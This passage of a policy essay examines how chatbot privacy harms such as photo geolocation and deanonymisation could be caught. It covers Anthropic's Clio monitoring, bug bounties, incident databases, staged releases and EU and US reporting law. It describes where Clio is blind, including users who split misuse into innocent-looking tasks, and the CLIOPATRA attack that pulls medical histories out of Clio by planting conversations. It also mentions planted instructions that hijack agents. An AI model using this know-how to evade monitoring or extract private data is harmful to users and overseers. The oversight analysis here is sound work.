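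To protect users, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. Another model then removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Anthropic published its tests of Clio in December 2024. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 invented chats to the correct topic out of 20. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. The team attributes the drop partly to the models' tendency to avoid such material, which also made the invented chats worse. To check privacy, the team had a model score the results from 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. The team estimates that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer could afford to do it every day.

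For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size, and a few authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. In this way, the company found and banned a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken its rules. It also ran Clio after its October 2024 release of a version of Claude that could operate a computer, because it knew it could not predict every risk. Tamkin and colleagues say the results helped refine Anthropic's safeguards, but don't name any new harm that this review revealed.

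### Would Clio have flagged "guess the place"?

If OpenAI had run a system like Anthropic's Clio in April 2025, it would almost certainly have noticed the surge in questions about where photographs were taken, but it probably would not have recognized a risk. In Clio, a model scores how concerning each conversation is from 1 to 5. A question about where a holiday photo was taken would get a low score, and so would the same question from a stalker, because Clio can't determine what a user intends.

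Anthropic's other safety filters had a related weakness. Clio showed that they often flagged harmless requests for help with a CV, possibly because CVs contain a lot of personal information. If so, the filters might miss a picture of a quiet street, which contains almost none until the model works out where it is.

An analyst would therefore need to examine the model's answers as well as users' requests. For example, Clio could record whether each answer named a country, a city, a street or no place. If the share naming a street jumped in the week after a launch, the developer would know that the model's ability had changed, even if every user was playing a game. An early-access trial could provide the same comparison before release.

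This would have saved little time with o3, because journalists reported the trend within a day. It would have been more useful with GPT-4o, which could already work out where many pictures were taken before doing so became a trend.

Unmasking pseudonymous accounts would be harder to detect. Few people may try it, and they can divide the work into innocent-looking tasks, as Li did with the interviewed scientists. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio, which finds patterns across many conversations, is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Clio would also have missed Fernando's problem, because a chat in which someone asks for a pharmacy's number and receives one looks like a success.

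### What outsiders can see of the usage data

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. When it reveals groups of conversations that break the company's rules, Anthropic passes the combined data to its Safeguards team. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) also describes letting researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received descriptions and counts but never the conversations. The partnerships began in February and Anthropic published the first results in August, so the arrangement could help outsiders confirm a harm but not catch one within days. Anthropic found that the process was slow and took a lot of staff time.

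Outside researchers also have to interpret the descriptions with care. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. The instructions for writing descriptions slightly favour wording that clearly describes harmful behaviour. A group called "finding where strangers live" might therefore consist mostly of harmless conversations with tourists, and an outside researcher couldn't read them to check.

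The privacy of these results is in dispute. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the data it was about to publish. The team couldn't identify anyone, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding their own conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented medical chats they targeted, with almost no mistakes.

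Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, partly because it doesn't publish the dates a study covers until afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The attack affected fewer chats on average as the total number grew. Anthropic therefore has good reason to be careful about what it publishes, but only a weak reason to stop analysing usage internally. It plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group, which would protect users but make rare harms less likely to appear in the published data.

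OpenAI publishes usage data too. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to classify a sample of conversations while protecting privacy. OpenAI now regularly updates such figures, which anyone can download. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages up to September from people on free and paid individual plans, and shows where people use ChatGPT and how much of that use is for work. The figures are useful to economists, but they come out weeks too late to give the public an early warning, and a sudden interest in street photos would be easy to miss in such broad categories.

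### Reporting a flaw to every developer that has it

People outside the company may notice a harm that its analysts miss, especially if it happens to them. Fernando learned from his callers that chatbots were giving out his number. But a complaint to Google would not necessarily have reached OpenAI, whose chatbot had also given out the number.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for people who test them in good faith, and a way to share reports among developers whose models have the same flaw. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) describes a working demonstration of this sharing: FLARE-AI, a website meant to send one report to several developers. Its creators consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, but so far only a few organisations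 have agreed to receive the reports.

The idea comes from computer security, where a researcher usually tells a company about a flaw privately and gives it time to release a fix before publishing the details. *FLARE-AI* (2026), the paper behind the website, cites evidence that this practice has improved security and greatly sped up the release of fixes. It should work well for flaws like the Gmail leak, which OpenAI could fix. It suits photo locating less well, because any fix that stopped stalkers would also block some tourists' requests. A shared report could still have prompted Google and Anthropic to measure their own models, and given organisations that help stalking victims information to act on.

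Testers also need to know that a company won't punish them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs reward programmes for companies, published standard terms for protecting testers that its customers can adopt. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, a company that adopts them promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, makes limited exceptions to its terms of service and supports testers if others bring claims against them. CyberScoop reported that the terms are meant to cover research on AI safety as well as security.

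The protection covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Someone who tests whether a chatbot can unmask Reddit users may be protected from legal claims by the chatbot's developer but still face one from Reddit or from a person she has unmasked. She can avoid much of that risk by testing on volunteers, though they need to resemble people who are trying to stay anonymous for the results to be useful.

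### What developers pay outsiders to find

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for some reports of problems with their AI products, but their rules exclude most of the harms in these cases. OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for safety problems in March, in addition to its existing one for security bugs. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets round its safeguards on a wide range of questions. Google pays up to $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

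| Developer | What it pays for | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Planted instructions that hijack a user's agent at least half the time; harmful actions by agents; some other direct harms to users, case by case | Jailbreaks in general; answers that are easy to find with a search engine |
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Other kinds of harmful answer |
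| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment problems as such |

OpenAI might have paid a reward for a report of the Gmail leak if the attack worked reliably enough, but probably not for a report that o3 could find the street in a holiday photo. For reports it judges case by case, OpenAI requires a direct path to "user harm" and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A person in an uploaded photo may not be a user, and no simple step would protect them. Google asks people to report harmful answers through a button in the product, but doesn't pay for these reports.

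Google (2023) ruled out rewards for harmful uses of AI that were "already possible with other tools". A company needs some such limit, or it would have to pay for every unpleasant fact that a chatbot repeats from the web. But this limit excludes almost every existing harm that AI has made quicker, cheaper or easier. A better rule would reward evidence that a new model can be used to do a known harm much more cheaply or accurately than the model it replaced. The tester would have to run both models on the same tasks, which would discourage vague complaints.

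Secrecy further limits what others can learn. Anthropic's testers must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need the company's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has fixed. This is sensible for biological threats, but it would be a poor model for privacy harms that occur across several chatbots. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticizes OpenAI for not letting outsiders see which reports it accepts or why.

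Even after a company accepts a report, it may take weeks to fix the problem. Radware reported the Gmail leak in June 2025, but OpenAI did not fix it until early August.

### Incident databases depend on the press

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI, but their databases usually record a harm only after journalists have reported it. The OECD's monitor, which recorded Grok's disclosure of home addresses, draws its cases mainly from news articles. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone but relies heavily on published reports as evidence.

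Incident databases are better at showing that separate stories describe the same kind of harm. A regulator who sees Grok giving out addresses in December and ChatGPT giving out a phone number in May can ask all developers about both. But the number of entries is a poor measure of how common a harm is. Journalists can test chatbots on themselves, as Matt Novak did, whereas a woman whose stalker found her with a chatbot may never learn that he used one. If she does, publicity may put her in more danger. A database would find more of these cases if it accepted confidential reports from the police and victims' organisations and published only the general pattern.

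### Slowing a release, or switching a feature off

A developer can give itself more time to notice a harm by releasing a model to some users first. Choosing those users at random and keeping the others on the old model allows the clearest comparison between the two models. For example, if a news story prompts more people to ask where photos were taken, such questions will increase in both groups. If the new model names the street far more often than the old one, the new model is the likely cause.

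Commercial releases rarely leave much time to spot new harms before access widens. OpenAI left only a day between launching GPT-6 for paying users and for free users. That is long enough to notice a viral game but not a rise in unmasking. Paying users may also use a chatbot differently from free users.

If the developer finds a harm, it may be able to switch off one feature and leave the rest of the product running, as Chinese companies did with photo recognition during the 2026 university entrance exam. How much this helps depends mainly on how easily people can do the same thing elsewhere.

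The case for switching off a feature is probably strongest for Meta's Muse, because few other assistants can search Meta's social networks. If Meta stopped Muse from linking pseudonymous accounts to real people, a stalker would lose a source that would be hard to replace. xAI could also have prevented much of the harm from Grok's sexualised pictures by acting sooner, because the tool was built into X, where the pictures spread. People could have made them with other software, but probably far fewer would have.

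Photo locating was a weaker case even in April 2025, because Claude and Gemini could already do some of it. By October 2026, models from many companies could do it too, and nobody can switch off the models people have already downloaded. A restriction by OpenAI alone would now do little to stop someone willing to use a different chatbot.

Speed also matters because some harms are permanent. If a chatbot gives a stalker someone's address, the company can switch off the feature, but the stalker will still have the address. Switching it off protects only people who haven't yet been harmed, so a delay of a few weeks is harmful even if no rival has caught up by then.

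### What AI laws require companies to report

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering these harms. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

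The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. One stalker with a photograph would not meet that definition, but an inexpensive way to unmask the members of any forum might, because the Act includes effects on fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have considerable freedom in deciding which ones they identify. A developer that has never measured how well its model can work out where a photo was taken could easily leave that risk out.

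The definition of a serious incident is wider in that it has no minimum number of victims. It covers death, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, even if the AI system contributed only indirectly. If a man used a chatbot to find a woman and then badly injured her, the case could qualify. If he only learned her address, the case could qualify only if somebody had breached such an obligation. Under the code, a developer has up to 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health or a breach of these obligations. This period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and some developers may never learn this.

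American state laws set a much higher threshold for reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Other reportable incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Stalking and deanonymisation fall outside these definitions, even if the victim dies. The law also lets the public report incidents, but only of the kinds it defines.

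New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report. The shorter deadline would help after a disaster involving a biological weapon, but it would not have made anyone report that o3 could locate street photos. The high reporting thresholds are useful because a small office that received every complaint about a chatbot might overlook the most important one. But they leave privacy harms to other laws, and Privacy International argues that the gaps in accountability for locating photos need urgent attention.

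### What data-protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals regardless of how many others a company has harmed. Someone whose address or phone number a chatbot gives out can ask the company to correct or delete the information and complain to a regulator. These rights are most useful to people who know what has happened, as Fernando did.

The GDPR also requires companies to report some data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours, but only a failure of security counts as a breach. A stranger who used the Gmail flaw to steal someone's messages would have caused one. A chatbot that correctly answers "where was this taken?" is working as designed, so the deadline would normally not apply. A stalker's own use of the answer may fall outside the GDPR, which exempts purely personal activities, although criminal law may still apply. The exemption doesn't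 cover the company that runs the chatbot.

The most useful duty for catching such harms early may be an older one in the GDPR. The law requires a company to assess the effect on people before it handles their personal data in a way that is likely to put them at high risk, and to review that assessment when the risk changes. Putting a much better model behind the same upload button could be such a change, even if the company has added no feature and nobody has reported an incident. Companies don't have to publish these assessments, but a European regulator can demand to see them. In April 2025, a regulator who read about the new game could have asked OpenAI to provide its assessment of image upload and say whether anyone had updated it for o3.
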